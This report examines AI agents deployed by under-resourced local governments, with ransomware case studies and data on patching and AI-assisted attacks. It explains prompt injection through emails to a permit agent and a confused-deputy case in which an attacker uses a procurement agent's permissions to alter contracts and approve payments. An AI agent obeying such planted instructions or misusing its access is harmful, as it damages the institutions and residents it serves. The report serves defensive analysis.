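# AI agents in poorly defended public institutions: the weakest-deployer problem

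## What is a weakest deployer?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Local governments in the United States have begun to use agents to answer residents, check permit applications and look up records. The weakest deployer is the organisation least able to prevent, notice or recover from a breach, out of all those that run agents on a given model. Many towns, counties and school districts are among the least able to do these things, and criminals have been attacking them for years.

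A town of 20,000 people with two IT staff might buy an agent to check emailed building permit applications for missing documents, a job that takes up much of a clerk's week. When a message arrives in the permit inbox, the agent opens it and its attachments, looks up the property in the town's records database, compares the application with a checklist, updates the file and drafts a reply. The permissions that let it do this are called its tool access, and here they cover one mailbox and one database. To use them, the agent needs a login. This is usually a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person and often has broad, lasting permissions.

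The town is invented, but each piece of the example exists somewhere. Data on how smaller cities use AI are scarce, as Berlin (2026) notes in *It's not foolproof*, a report on Centralia, Missouri. Lebanon, New Hampshire, has just under 16,000 residents and a chief innovation and AI officer, who said in Government Technology's *Beyond Limits* that in smaller organisations one person might handle IT, data privacy and data governance. Kyle, Texas, a city of 75,000, runs a Salesforce agent for its non-emergency hotline and plans to extend it to permitting and code enforcement, according to Route Fifty's *Growing Texas city turns to agentic AI to help with customer service* (2025). Tyler Technologies already sells permit software with built-in AI for file review and staff assistance, described in its *AI in Enterprise Permitting & Licensing*.

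Kyle started its agent on council agendas and other public documents, a step its IT director called "high value but low risk". That seems right, because an agent that can only repeat public documents has no secrets to leak. The permit agent in the example town is riskier because it reads whatever strangers send and can change official records.

The purchase has enlarged what security engineers call the town's attack surface, all the points at which an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. A hostile email used to work only if a person acted on it, but now the agent alone may be enough because of prompt injection, in which text placed in something a model reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. How much the attacker gains then depends on the agent's tool access. The standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions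 its task needs. Under that rule, the agent could read permit files but not tax or police records, change only a file's status, and save its replies for the clerk to send. Setting up these limits takes time, and two people who also look after every laptop in town hall may well give the agent an existing administrator login instead.

Joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted program doing its work. The agent has become a confused deputy, a trusted program that an attacker tricks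 into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving a permit agent write access to a records database seems to conflict with that advice.

### The same model in two places

The weakest-deployer claim is that risk depends on the deployer's defences as well as on the model, so the same model can be safe at one organisation and dangerous at another. The AI industry accepts at least the core of this claim. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a prompt injection that does little inside a tightly confined agent but could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes if the agent can reach the whole file system and stored passwords.

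A rough formula makes the claim more exact:

*expected yearly loss = hostile messages that reach the agent × share of them the model follows × loss from each success*

Only the middle term, the share of hostile messages that the model follows, depends mainly on the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents in two towns each receive 200 hostile messages a year and the model follows one in 200. Each town then suffers one successful attack a year. In the first town, the agent can change only the status of permit files, and a clerk restores them from the previous night's backup at a cost of $500. In the second, the agent has an administrator login and nobody reads the logs, so the attack costs $500,000. Halving the model's failure rate would halve both losses, but the second town would still lose a thousand times as much as the first. A model that never followed planted instructions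 would prevent these losses in both towns. It would not protect an agent whose keys had been stolen, because the attacker could use the agent's permissions without going through the model.

There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. *AI in Local Government* (Heaton, 2026), written for the National League of Cities, cites an IBM report on data breaches in which 97% of AI-related security incidents involved systems without proper limits on what they could access. This is consistent with the claim, but poor limits may simply be very common. Without the same figure for organisations that had no incident, we can't tell how much those limits matter.

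Preventing an incident, noticing it and recovering from it are separate abilities, and a town with excellent backups may have nobody watching its network. The term "weakest deployer" is therefore probably better applied to a group of organisations at the bottom of the range than to a single one.

People confuse the claim with two others, one of which is that the model itself is unsafe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of safety. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model might do regardless of application, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its context of use, as when engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. A model could do well on every upstream test and still be dangerous in the example town with the administrator login.

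*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that, with few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered by looking at the model alone. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the link in it will lead to a shop or a malicious site. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the argument to apply less strongly to prompt injection, where the model's own resistance matters. The weakest-deployer claim requires only the milder view in a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place of use.

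The other claim is that criminals use AI to attack, which is true. In one campaign that Heaton mentions, hackers used the AI model Claude for 80 to 90% of their operations before its developer, Anthropic, disrupted the campaign. But such attacks also threaten towns that have never bought an agent. Heaton therefore lists two threats with different victims. Prompt injection threatens governments whose AI tools handle outside emails, documents and forms, while AI-led attacks threaten small and mid-sized offices with few IT resources, whatever software they run. The threats compound because, as attacks get cheaper, more small offices become worth attacking, including those that have just connected an agent to their records.

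### Who decides what

A town seldom deals with the supplier, the company that made the model and provides access to it. It usually buys from a software vendor, a firm that builds a product on a supplier's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems and data.

Tyler Technologies' *AI Solution Terms of Service*, which the company, a large seller of software to American local governments, updated in March 2026, give an unusually clear picture of how these parties divide the decisions. If the example town bought its agent on those terms, the division would look like this:

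| Matter | Who decides or answers |
|---|---|
| Which model runs underneath | The vendor, which may replace it without notice |
| What the agent may read and change | The town, which must apply least privilege |
| When a person must review the agent's work | The town, though it may not let the agent make payments or unsupervised decisions |
| Monitoring the agent | The town; the vendor accepts no duty to monitor |
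| Stopping a dangerous agent | The vendor may suspend it; the town must revoke its logins after a security incident |
| Responsibility for what the agent does | The town, as if it had acted directly |

Tyler Technologies also passes on terms from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, so a supplier's usage policy can bind a town that has never had contact with that supplier. Tyler disclaims liability for harm related to criminals who access or use the AI.

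Much of this is ordinary contract drafting, and there is a case for it because the town knows which records are sensitive and the vendor does not. But the terms are written for a customer who can do what they require. The two IT staff must set narrow permissions, test the agent, monitor it and change its credentials when people leave, and the underlying model may change without their knowledge. The terms do not require them to show that they have done any of this. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which AI developers often leave security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks, whereas cloud computing firms publish models of shared responsibility that set out which side secures what.

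How much a company can see of its customers' use also varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with Breeze Agent, from the business-software firm HubSpot. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it, and can see how customers use the agent. HubSpot may leave design and configuration to users and may see only part of what happens afterwards. A town that buys through a vendor is probably closer to the HubSpot case.

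Sources define "deployer" differently. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a deployer is any person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its own authority, so the town is the deployer. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word for those who serve agents to users, which makes the vendor the deployer and the town a user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't use the word. They refer to developers, vendors and operators, and the town is presumably an operator. The vendor's and the town's roles can also overlap. Tyler Technologies sells agents that it has partly configured and a studio in which clients build their own, so the vendor, the town or both may have chosen a given agent's permissions.

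The meaning of "deployer" matters when assigning duties. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators argue responsibility should lie with the deployer, not the seller of the model, but its interviewees add that deployers struggle to oversee every agent they run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a harmful action back through tools, agent, user, operator and developer, and finds that none of them is obviously responsible. From here on, this report uses "deployer" in the AI Act's sense to mean the town, because the town's passwords, backups and staff largely determine how far an intruder gets, although a vendor that hosts the software controls part of the defence.

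### Why local governments are the test case

The best evidence on how well towns defend themselves comes from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. A typical attack has five stages. First, the attacker gets in. This can be done with a stolen password if the town does not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login. The attacker can also use a known exploited vulnerability, a published software flaw that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists because attackers are already using it. The town remains exposed to the flaw during the patching lag, the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Second, the attacker spreads to other machines, looking for administrator passwords, service accounts and backups. Third, many attackers copy out sensitive files.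 Kaine (2026), writing for the equipment maker Motorola Solutions, puts the fastest observed time from entry to theft at 72 minutes. Fourth, the attacker encrypts the town's files, and staff can no longer open them. Fifth, the attacker demands money for the key and, if data was stolen, for a promise not to publish it. When the Qilin group attacked Cleveland Municipal Court in early 2025, the court closed for a week and took more than three weeks to return to normal operations, Heaton reports.

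Local governments are a good example partly because there are so many of them and many are poorly defended. CISA calls such bodies "target rich, cyber poor", and its *Cybersecurity for K-12 Education* applies the phrase to school districts that hold a great deal of personal data and lack the means to protect it. Most small public bodies cannot afford to defend themselves, or even to find out whether they are under attack, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Addresses 'Cyber Poor' Small Biz, Local Government*. Those in charge are often part-time volunteers with other jobs, according to CISA's *The Top Four Things Tech Manufacturers can do*.

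Public institutions also leave a paper trail when they are attacked. A private company can often pay a ransom quietly, but a town usually has to approve emergency spending in a public meeting, answer to auditors and respond to records requests, so outsiders can learn what failed and what the repairs cost. Attacks on American cities have been well documented since at least March 2018, when ransomware hit Atlanta. Few other groups of weak defenders have more than eight years of comparable evidence.

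That evidence concerns ordinary computer systems, and it is debatable how much of it applies to agents. The record should be a fair guide if attacks on agents succeed for the same reasons as attacks on mail servers, such as shared passwords and logs that nobody reads, but if agents fail in new ways, relying on it may lead institutions to underestimate the danger or look for it in the wrong places. So the first question is what agents add to the risks these institutions already face.

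The second is whether access to agents should depend on a security floor, a minimum set of protections for deployers. Suppliers could make the floor an access condition, which customers must meet before using a model or one of its functions. The example town might then need MFA, tested backups and a narrow service account before it could use a permit agent. Its building department, which wanted the agent because it was short of staff, might never get one.

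## How do attackers get into local governments?

Comparitech, which reviews security software and tracks ransomware attacks, counted 187 attacks on government bodies worldwide in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns Study* (2026) reports that this was 13% more than the 165 in the previous half-year. The new total is below the 208 that Comparitech first reported for the first half of 2025 but above the 126 counted for early 2024, so the series shows no steady trend. Government bodies accounted for about 4% of the 4,217 attacks across all sectors that Comparitech's *Ransomware Roundup* (2026) lists for the first half of 2026.

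Comparitech builds these counts from victims' public statements and from the websites where ransomware gangs name the organisations they claim to have attacked. It calls an attack confirmed if the victim discloses ransomware, or admits to a cyberattack that matches a gang's claim. Victims confirmed 89 of the 187 attacks. The only evidence for the other 98 is the gangs' own claims, which are sometimes false. In January 2026 a new gang called 0APT claimed more than 80 victims, and Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) left all of them out because many could not be verified. The count therefore doesn't support Infosecurity Magazine's statement that encryption now disrupts a government body every day.

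The count also misses attacks that the victim keeps quiet about and the gang never posts, perhaps because it was paid. Governments are more open about attacks than companies are. In the first half of 2025, victims confirmed half of the attacks on government but only 8% of those on businesses outside health care and education, a gap that Comparitech attributes largely to disclosure rules.

Reporting rules probably distort comparisons between countries too, because American organisations must report data breaches above certain thresholds to state officials and many countries have no such law. American public bodies accounted for 31% of the attacks in early 2026, or about 58. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that the size of the US population explains the high share, but India has about four times as many people and had only nine recorded attacks in the first half of 2025, against 72 in the United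 States. None of the nine was confirmed by the victim.

Comparitech also defines government broadly. Its list for early 2025 includes the Hungarian National Museum, the State Bar of Texas and the British Horseracing Authority, so the number of towns and counties is lower than the headline figure.

Attacks appear much more common in surveys than in counts of recorded attacks. *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2023* (2023), a survey commissioned by the security company Sophos, covered 225 state and local governments in 14 countries, and 69% said that ransomware had hit them in the previous year. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, so 58 recorded attacks in six months would mean that well under 1% suffer one in a year.

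Differing definitions explain a little of this gap, because about a fifth of Sophos's victims stopped the attack before the criminals encrypted anything. But about half of all respondents still had files encrypted. Public counts surely miss many attacks, and people whose employer was recently attacked may be more willing to answer a survey about attacks. Neither figure is a sound estimate of a particular town's yearly risk.

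### Flaws, passwords and email

Attackers exploit software flaws, use stolen passwords, and often send emails that trick someone into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. A town that can afford to fix only one thing this year would want to know which route is most common, but the two best-known sources disagree.

In Sophos's 2023 survey, state and local governments blamed exploited vulnerabilities for 38% of attacks, compromised credentials for 30% and email for 25%. These figures come from only 155 governments that had been attacked, so the larger shares have a margin of error of seven or eight points, and the order of the first two is uncertain. In Sophos's *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey of 2,158 victims in all sectors, email was far ahead, with malicious email accounting for 26% of attacks and phishing for 24%. Exploited vulnerabilities fell to 18%, from 32% a year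 earlier.

By contrast, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that exploited vulnerabilities rose to 31% of breaches across all sectors, becoming the most common way in for the first time in the report's history. The full-length version, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), has separate chapters on public administration and on organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

| Source | Who was attacked | Exploited flaw | Stolen or abused credentials | Email or phishing |
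|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2023 | State and local governments | 38% | 30% | 25% |
| Sophos, 2026 | All sectors | 18% | 23% | 50% |
| Verizon, 2026 | All sectors | 31% | 13% | 16% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Public administration | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Education | 34% | 8% | 22% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Organisations under 1,000 staff | 26% | 13% | 9% |

Part of the conflict comes from what each company counts. Sophos asks only about ransomware and includes attacks that the victim stopped in time, which were 41% of the total in 2026. Verizon counts confirmed data breaches of every kind, including espionage. Its public administration category covers national governments as well as towns, and espionage was the motive in 33% of the breaches where the motive was known. One of Verizon's examples is the Chinese state hackers who reached the US Treasury through a flaw in a supplier's software.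 The 40% figure therefore partly reflects how foreign intelligence services get into ministries.

A small town probably has more in common with Verizon's smaller organisations. Of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, about 96% had fewer than 1,000 employees. The gangs that attack these smaller organisations are often opportunists who break in wherever they find an opening. Even Verizon's data link more of these attacks to compromised credentials (38%) than to unpatched flaws (29%) in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access equipment between an office network and the internet.

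The two companies also learn about causes in different ways. Sophos asks IT and security managers whether they know the root cause of an attack that may have happened a year earlier. Verizon sorts incident records from almost 100 contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. These records should be more reliable than memory, since an investigator has usually looked at the logs. But an attack can fit more than one category. If an attacker steals a clerk's password with a phishing email and then uses it on an unpatched firewall, the clerk's manager may remember the email while the investigator may record the firewall flaw.

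Timing accounts for some of the rest. Verizon's incidents run from late 2024 to late 2025, while Sophos's respondents described the 12 months before a survey conducted from January to March 2026. Attackers may have changed their methods over that time. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), which summarises cases handled by Cisco's incident responders, lists phishing as the most common way in for the first time since the second quarter of 2025. It accounted for over a third of the cases with a known entry point. Public administration and health care tied as the sectors that called on these responders most. But the Sophos and Verizon periods overlap for much of 2025, so a change in methods can't fully explain the difference.

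Neither source covers small towns well. Sophos surveys only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so a town of 20,000 people might just qualify, but a village with a handful of staff would not. The smallest organisations in the 2026 survey, those with 100 to 250 employees, stopped 34% of attacks before any encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for the largest. Still smaller ones are unlikely to do better. Verizon warns that few of its contributors supply government data, which makes its public-sector figures more prone to bias. All three companies also sell security products or services, which is a reason to be careful with their advice and, to a lesser extent, their numbers.

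Many public-sector breaches involve no attacker. In Verizon's data, insiders were responsible for 44% of these breaches, and simple errors made up 31% of the total. Nearly nine in ten errors involved sending information to the wrong person, often by letter. Verizon excludes errors and deliberate misuse when it calculates the overall share of breaches that began with each method of entry, and presumably does the same for each sector.

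Verizon's records seem the better guide to how intruders get in. Sophos's 2023 survey is small and old, but it is the only one of these sources limited to state and local government. In both, exploited software flaws are the most common way into public bodies, and no single route accounts for more than about 40% of cases. A town that installed every software update on the day of release would therefore still be open to most of the attacks in either set of figures.

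### Dallas, 2023

Percentages show little about what happens once an attacker is inside. The best sources for that are the official reports that some governments publish after an attack. Dallas is far from a weak deployer. In 2023 the city had about 200 IT staff, a security team of 35 and a security budget of $7.8 million. That February, CISA finished a two-week exercise in which its specialists attacked the city's network to find weaknesses.

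According to the City of Dallas's after-action report (2023), a ransomware group called Royal used a service account's credentials to connect to a city server on 7 April 2023. GovTech's *Dallas CIO reveals details on ransomware attack and response* reports that the city's chief information officer would not say how Royal had stolen the credentials, citing continuing investigations. The public record therefore doesn't explain the theft, which could have started with an email, a software flaw or a careless contractor.

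From that server, Royal moved through the network with commercial remote-management tools, the kind IT staff use to repair a computer from another building. It installed beacons, small programs that contact the attacker for instructions, and collected more credentials and lists of users and devices. It copied out about 1.17 terabytes of data through the first server.

At 2:04 a.m. on 3 May, Royal began encrypting the city's files, using Microsoft's administration tools to reach one server after another. Staff identified a possible attack at 2:54 and began disconnecting servers at 11:00. The city had to rebuild or restore 230 servers and 1,168 workstations.

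By then Royal had been inside for 26 days. The City of Dallas gives the figure as 27, compares it with an industry average of 204 days to identify a breach, and credits its security programme for the difference. This seems too generous, because staff did not notice the intruders until 50 minutes after Royal revealed itself by starting the encryption. If the group had only wanted to copy files, it might have stayed much longer.

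The most obvious missing control is a limit on where the service account could log in. Software usually performs the same few actions from the same machine, so an administrator can block its login everywhere else, or at least set an alert for attempts. MFA is a poor fit for service accounts because a program can't approve a prompt on a phone. Allowing only approved remote-management tools would also have helped, and the city removed remote-management tools from its network during the recovery. The after-action report criticises Dallas for running several important applications on software its makers no longer supported, but it identifies the service account as the point of entry.

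The permit agent in the example town would run on this kind of account. Dallas had a security team and a contractor to watch its logs, but Royal still used the account for nearly four weeks before anyone noticed.

### Hackney, 2020

The London borough of Hackney, with a population of just under 300,000, lost access to many of its systems in a cyberattack in October 2020. Computer Weekly attributes the attack to a gang called Pysa, which exploited old servers on the council's premises. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reprimanded the council in July 2024 after an investigation.

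The ICO's *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024) identifies two main failings. The council had a system for managing security patches but had not made sure that it covered every device. It had also left an insecure password on a dormant account that was still connected to its servers. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, called the breach "a clear and avoidable error".

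The sources differ slightly on how the attackers used the account and the missing patches. A press notice from the ICO (2024) attributes their access to both. A news report reposted in Vumetric's *London council accuses watchdog of 'exaggerating' danger of 2020 raid* (2024) says they used the account's password to get into the first server. Both may be right, if the attackers then used unpatched flaws to get into other servers.

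The attackers then encrypted about 440,000 files and deleted some of the backups. Deleting backups normally takes administrator rights, which suggests they had gained much more access than an abandoned account should have allowed. The ICO's notice does not record how long they were inside.

Hackney disputes the reprimand, saying the regulator misunderstood the details and exaggerated the danger to residents' data. That objection mainly concerns how much harm followed, and it does little to weaken the case for closing old accounts. Disabling the account when its last user stopped needing it would have required only the time to find it. But someone had to know it existed, and a council with thousands of current and former staff accumulates many accounts.

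### Nevada, 2025

Nevada's state government has far more resources than any town, but the attack on it is a useful example because it began in an unusual way and officials published a review within three months. On 24 August 2025, the state's technology office found that many of its virtual machines, which are servers that exist as software, had stopped working. Staff soon confirmed that the cause was ransomware.

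The attackers got in months earlier, when a user downloaded a program from a fake source, according to the Nevada Governor's Technology Office's *AAR Executive Briefing*. Downloads are the rarest cause of ransomware in Sophos's surveys, at 1% of attacks on state and local governments in 2023 and 2% in all sectors in 2026, so a town that set its priorities by those percentages would address downloads last.

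One person's download should not be enough to put a state's servers at risk, because encrypting them requires permissions well beyond an ordinary user's. The attacker had months to get those permissions. The way Nevada organizes its computer systems probably made the consequences worse. Its agencies run their own systems but also depend on shared platforms, so a failure in a shared platform reaches offices that never had contact with the infected computer. The technology office notes that these dependencies also forced it to restore services in a careful order. *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025), a statement from the governor's office, reports that recovery took 28 days and that the state paid no ransom.

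The usual protection against a bad download is to let computers run only approved programs. A weaker and cheaper version is to stop ordinary users from installing software, but this fails if the attacker fools an administrator. Separate logins for managing servers would have made the attacker's next step harder in either case.

### What the cases share

In all three cases the attackers used something that the government's systems already trusted. In Dallas, Royal had a valid login; in Hackney, the intruders had a forgotten one; and in Nevada, a user brought in the malicious program. None of the official accounts mentions a new or especially clever technique. The Dallas attackers did much of the rest with ordinary administrative tools, which can make an intruder hard to tell apart from city staff.

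Dallas and Nevada also discovered their attacks only when their systems began to fail. By then the intruders had been inside for 26 days in Dallas and for months in Nevada, and a person reading the right log could have stopped them in that time. The fastest thefts take little over an hour, as Kaine reported, and no small town could respond to those by hand.

At least two of the governments already had the type of control they needed, but it did not cover everything. Hackney's patch management missed some devices. Dallas had a central login platform with MFA, but it covered only a little over 200 of the city's more than 860 applications. The same problem may exist on a larger scale, since 97% of the victims who blamed stolen credentials in Sophos's 2026 survey had MFA somewhere in the organisation. A checklist that records only whether a town has MFA or a patching system would have passed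 both Dallas and Hackney.

Three cases can't show how common these methods are. They come from governments large enough to produce or attract an official investigation, which small towns rarely do. Two of the three attacks depended on access to an account, but in Verizon's public-sector figures, attackers exploit software flaws much more often than they use credentials. The cases therefore probably make passwords look more important than they are.

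The point about coverage still seems likely to hold for small towns, perhaps more strongly. Closing old accounts, restricting service accounts and approving software are routine tasks, but each depends on an up-to-date list of what the organisation has. Dallas had a security team of 35 and was still building its database of hardware and software when it wrote its after-action report. In the example town, the same job would fall to two people who also staff the help desk.

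## Why do known security holes stay open?

When a software company learns of a flaw in its product, it usually writes a fix, called a patch, and sends it to customers. The customers still have to install it, and many take weeks or never finish. Small institutions have few people to do this work, some of their software no longer gets patches, and the number of urgent flaws has been rising. Attackers have also begun to use AI to find unpatched systems.

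### What it takes to install a fix

When the maker of the example town's document server releases a patch, one of the two IT staff first has to learn that it exists. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* cites a forecast of about 66,000 newly published flaws in 2026, or 181 a day. Nobody in a small town hall can read that many notices, so the staff depend on someone else to say which ones matter. The US government's National Vulnerability Database now helps less with this. Since April 2026 it has given priority to flaws that attackers already use and to flaws in software that federal agencies run or other critical software, and the rest may wait indefinitely for an analyst. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is much shorter, but a flaw is added only after attacks have begun.

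The staff then have to find every machine that runs the software, which Hackney failed to do. They might patch the server they know about and miss a copy that the parks department set up years ago.

The town then has to test the patch, because it can break other programs, such as the link between the document server and the permit database. A large organisation tries the patch on a copy of the system. A town with no copy can install the patch untested or wait to see whether other customers report trouble. Waiting is sensible for most patches but dangerous for the few that close a flaw attackers are already exploiting. The server may also have to go offline during installation, which is awkward for a permit office and much worse for emergency dispatch. Someone has to install the patch at night and then check that it worked.

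Sometimes the town can't install the patch because a vendor runs the system. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, finds that many government contracts contain no enforceable security requirements. Some vendors are slow to supply fixes, and small agencies have little leverage to hurry them. Other systems are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. Replacing these systems is expensive and can take years to fit into a budget, and even Dallas had not replaced all of its unsupported software.

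Some of these cases allow a cheaper option. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations that can't patch a system promptly to consider removing it or protecting it another way. If residents don't need the town's document server, the town could make it reachable only from inside town hall.

### How long it takes

Verizon's 2026 report found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a known exploited vulnerability, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The sample was about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

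If organisations finished fixing only 26% of the flaws, the 43-day figure probably covers only those flaws. The 26% therefore seems more worrying than the 43 days.

Qualys, which sells software that scans networks for flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys customers took a median of nine days to close a flaw after detecting it, the same as before. But 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the previous year, and 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

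The gap between nine days and 43 probably arises because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when the organisation has dealt with it everywhere. Suppose a town has ten affected machines, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each has a 9% chance of staying unpatched. If those chances are independent, the town has a 39% chance of patching all ten (0.91^10). In practice, the same neglected machines probably miss one patch after another, so the chance of patching all ten would be higher.

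Abbasi argues that defenders are working as hard as before but have more to do. Cases in the Qualys data rose by 78% in a year. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's data, the median number of known exploited flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the increase at nearly 50%. Qualys and Tenable both sell products that promise to relieve this burden, so they have an interest in describing it as unmanageable.

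Atkinson reports an objection from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which made the forecast of 66,000 flaws. The Forum calculates that attackers are using, or are reasonably likely to use, only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026, and that the number needing urgent work has stayed almost flat. On this view, a town could cope if it ignored the other 93%. That is probably good advice, but better sorting alone would not have solved the problem in 2025, because Verizon's figures for that year already cover only flaws that attackers use.

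None of these figures separates governments from other organisations, so they can't show whether towns patch more slowly than companies. There is some reason to suspect that small towns do. At least some of the data comes from customers of scanning companies, so it would leave out a town that can't afford a scanner, and such a town might not know it had anything to patch.

### The exposure window

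A flaw is most dangerous between the day attackers start using it and the day a town installs the fix. Suppose the vendor releases a patch on day 0, attackers begin using the flaw on day 5, and the town finishes patching on day 43. The town is exposed for 43 − 5 = 38 days. If attackers start on day 1 instead, it is exposed for 42 days.

| Days of exposure | Attacks start on day 5 | Attacks start on day 1 | Attacks start 7 days before the patch |
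|---|---|---|---|
| Town patches on day 43 | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| Town patches on day 7 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The last column may be close to current conditions. Atkinson cites an estimate in Google's *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly lower this average, so the typical flaw may be exploited later. But when attacks do come before the patch, even a town that installs every patch on the day of release is exposed for a time.

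When attacks start earlier, the town that patches within a week is exposed for six days instead of two. The slow town's exposure grows by only about a tenth, because it was already open to attack for most of the period.

For the weakest deployers, the falling cost of attacks probably matters more than their increasing speed, because cheaper attacks are more common. Suppose the slow town has a 1% chance of a break-in through the flaw on each exposed day. Over 38 days, starting on day 5, this adds up to a 32% chance. If attacks start on day 1 instead, the chance rises only to 34%. If they still start on day 5 but the daily chance doubles to 2%, it rises to 54%, and the town would have to finish patching by day 24 to get back to 32%. These percentages are invented, and real attacks come in waves.

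### What AI has changed so far

There is now official evidence of both changes. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to carry out stages of a cyberattack. Their makers originally intended them for security testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission.

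Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that these frameworks are cheap to run because attackers can pair them with capable open models or buy access from illicit resellers. The frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and adjust at once when an attempt fails. The NCSC warned that they can find a forgotten key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years. An abandoned account like Hackney's is a similar weakness.

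American agencies describe much the same thing. By November 2026, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, some at state and local governments. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of largely automated campaigns since at least October, against targets including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

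The FBI says AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrator control. An organisation that fixes its most severe flaws first may therefore leave such a path open. The FBI also recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen logins and isolate infected machines, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. That might suit a town with nobody on duty at night, provided someone can set it up.

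The scale of the problem is hard to judge because the NCSC's "marked rise" and CISA's "numerous" come without counts, and the FBI did not name the agencies that attackers had targeted. Earlier in November, the NCSC's annual report described a surge in newly discovered flaws, with large companies fixing hundreds in a single update. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. AI can't explain much of the slowdown in Verizon's patching figures, because the data predate the boom in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security.

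The agencies agree that attackers are using AI against old weaknesses. The NCSC found nothing new in the flaws attackers are exploiting and believes that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. CISA finds that the AI frameworks attackers use change neither their techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks are noisy for now, so organizations that monitor their systems can detect them easily.

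This is good news for an organisation that can follow the advice, but less so for a town that already struggled to do so when attacks were slower. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws, those that meet all four of its risk criteria, within three days and to check whether anyone had already broken in, CyberScoop reports. One reason was AI's effect on the speed of attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The order does not bind towns, though CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar policies.

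### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Many counties use Microsoft's SharePoint to manage documents and internal work. In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw that gave them full control of a SharePoint server without a password, according to Conduit Street's *Zero-Day SharePoint Hack Targets Governments, Businesses* (2025), written for Maryland's counties.

Prompt patching would not have been enough at first. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that Microsoft's 8 July update only partly fixed the weaknesses, so a county that installed it immediately was still vulnerable. Microsoft later found that attacks had begun on 7 July, SecurityWeek reports, although the first public reports concerned attempts on 18 July. CISA added the flaw to its list on 20 July, by which time a county waiting for that listing had been exposed for 13 days. Microsoft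 initially offered only temporary protections, which attackers bypassed, and then released patches for the versions it still supported.

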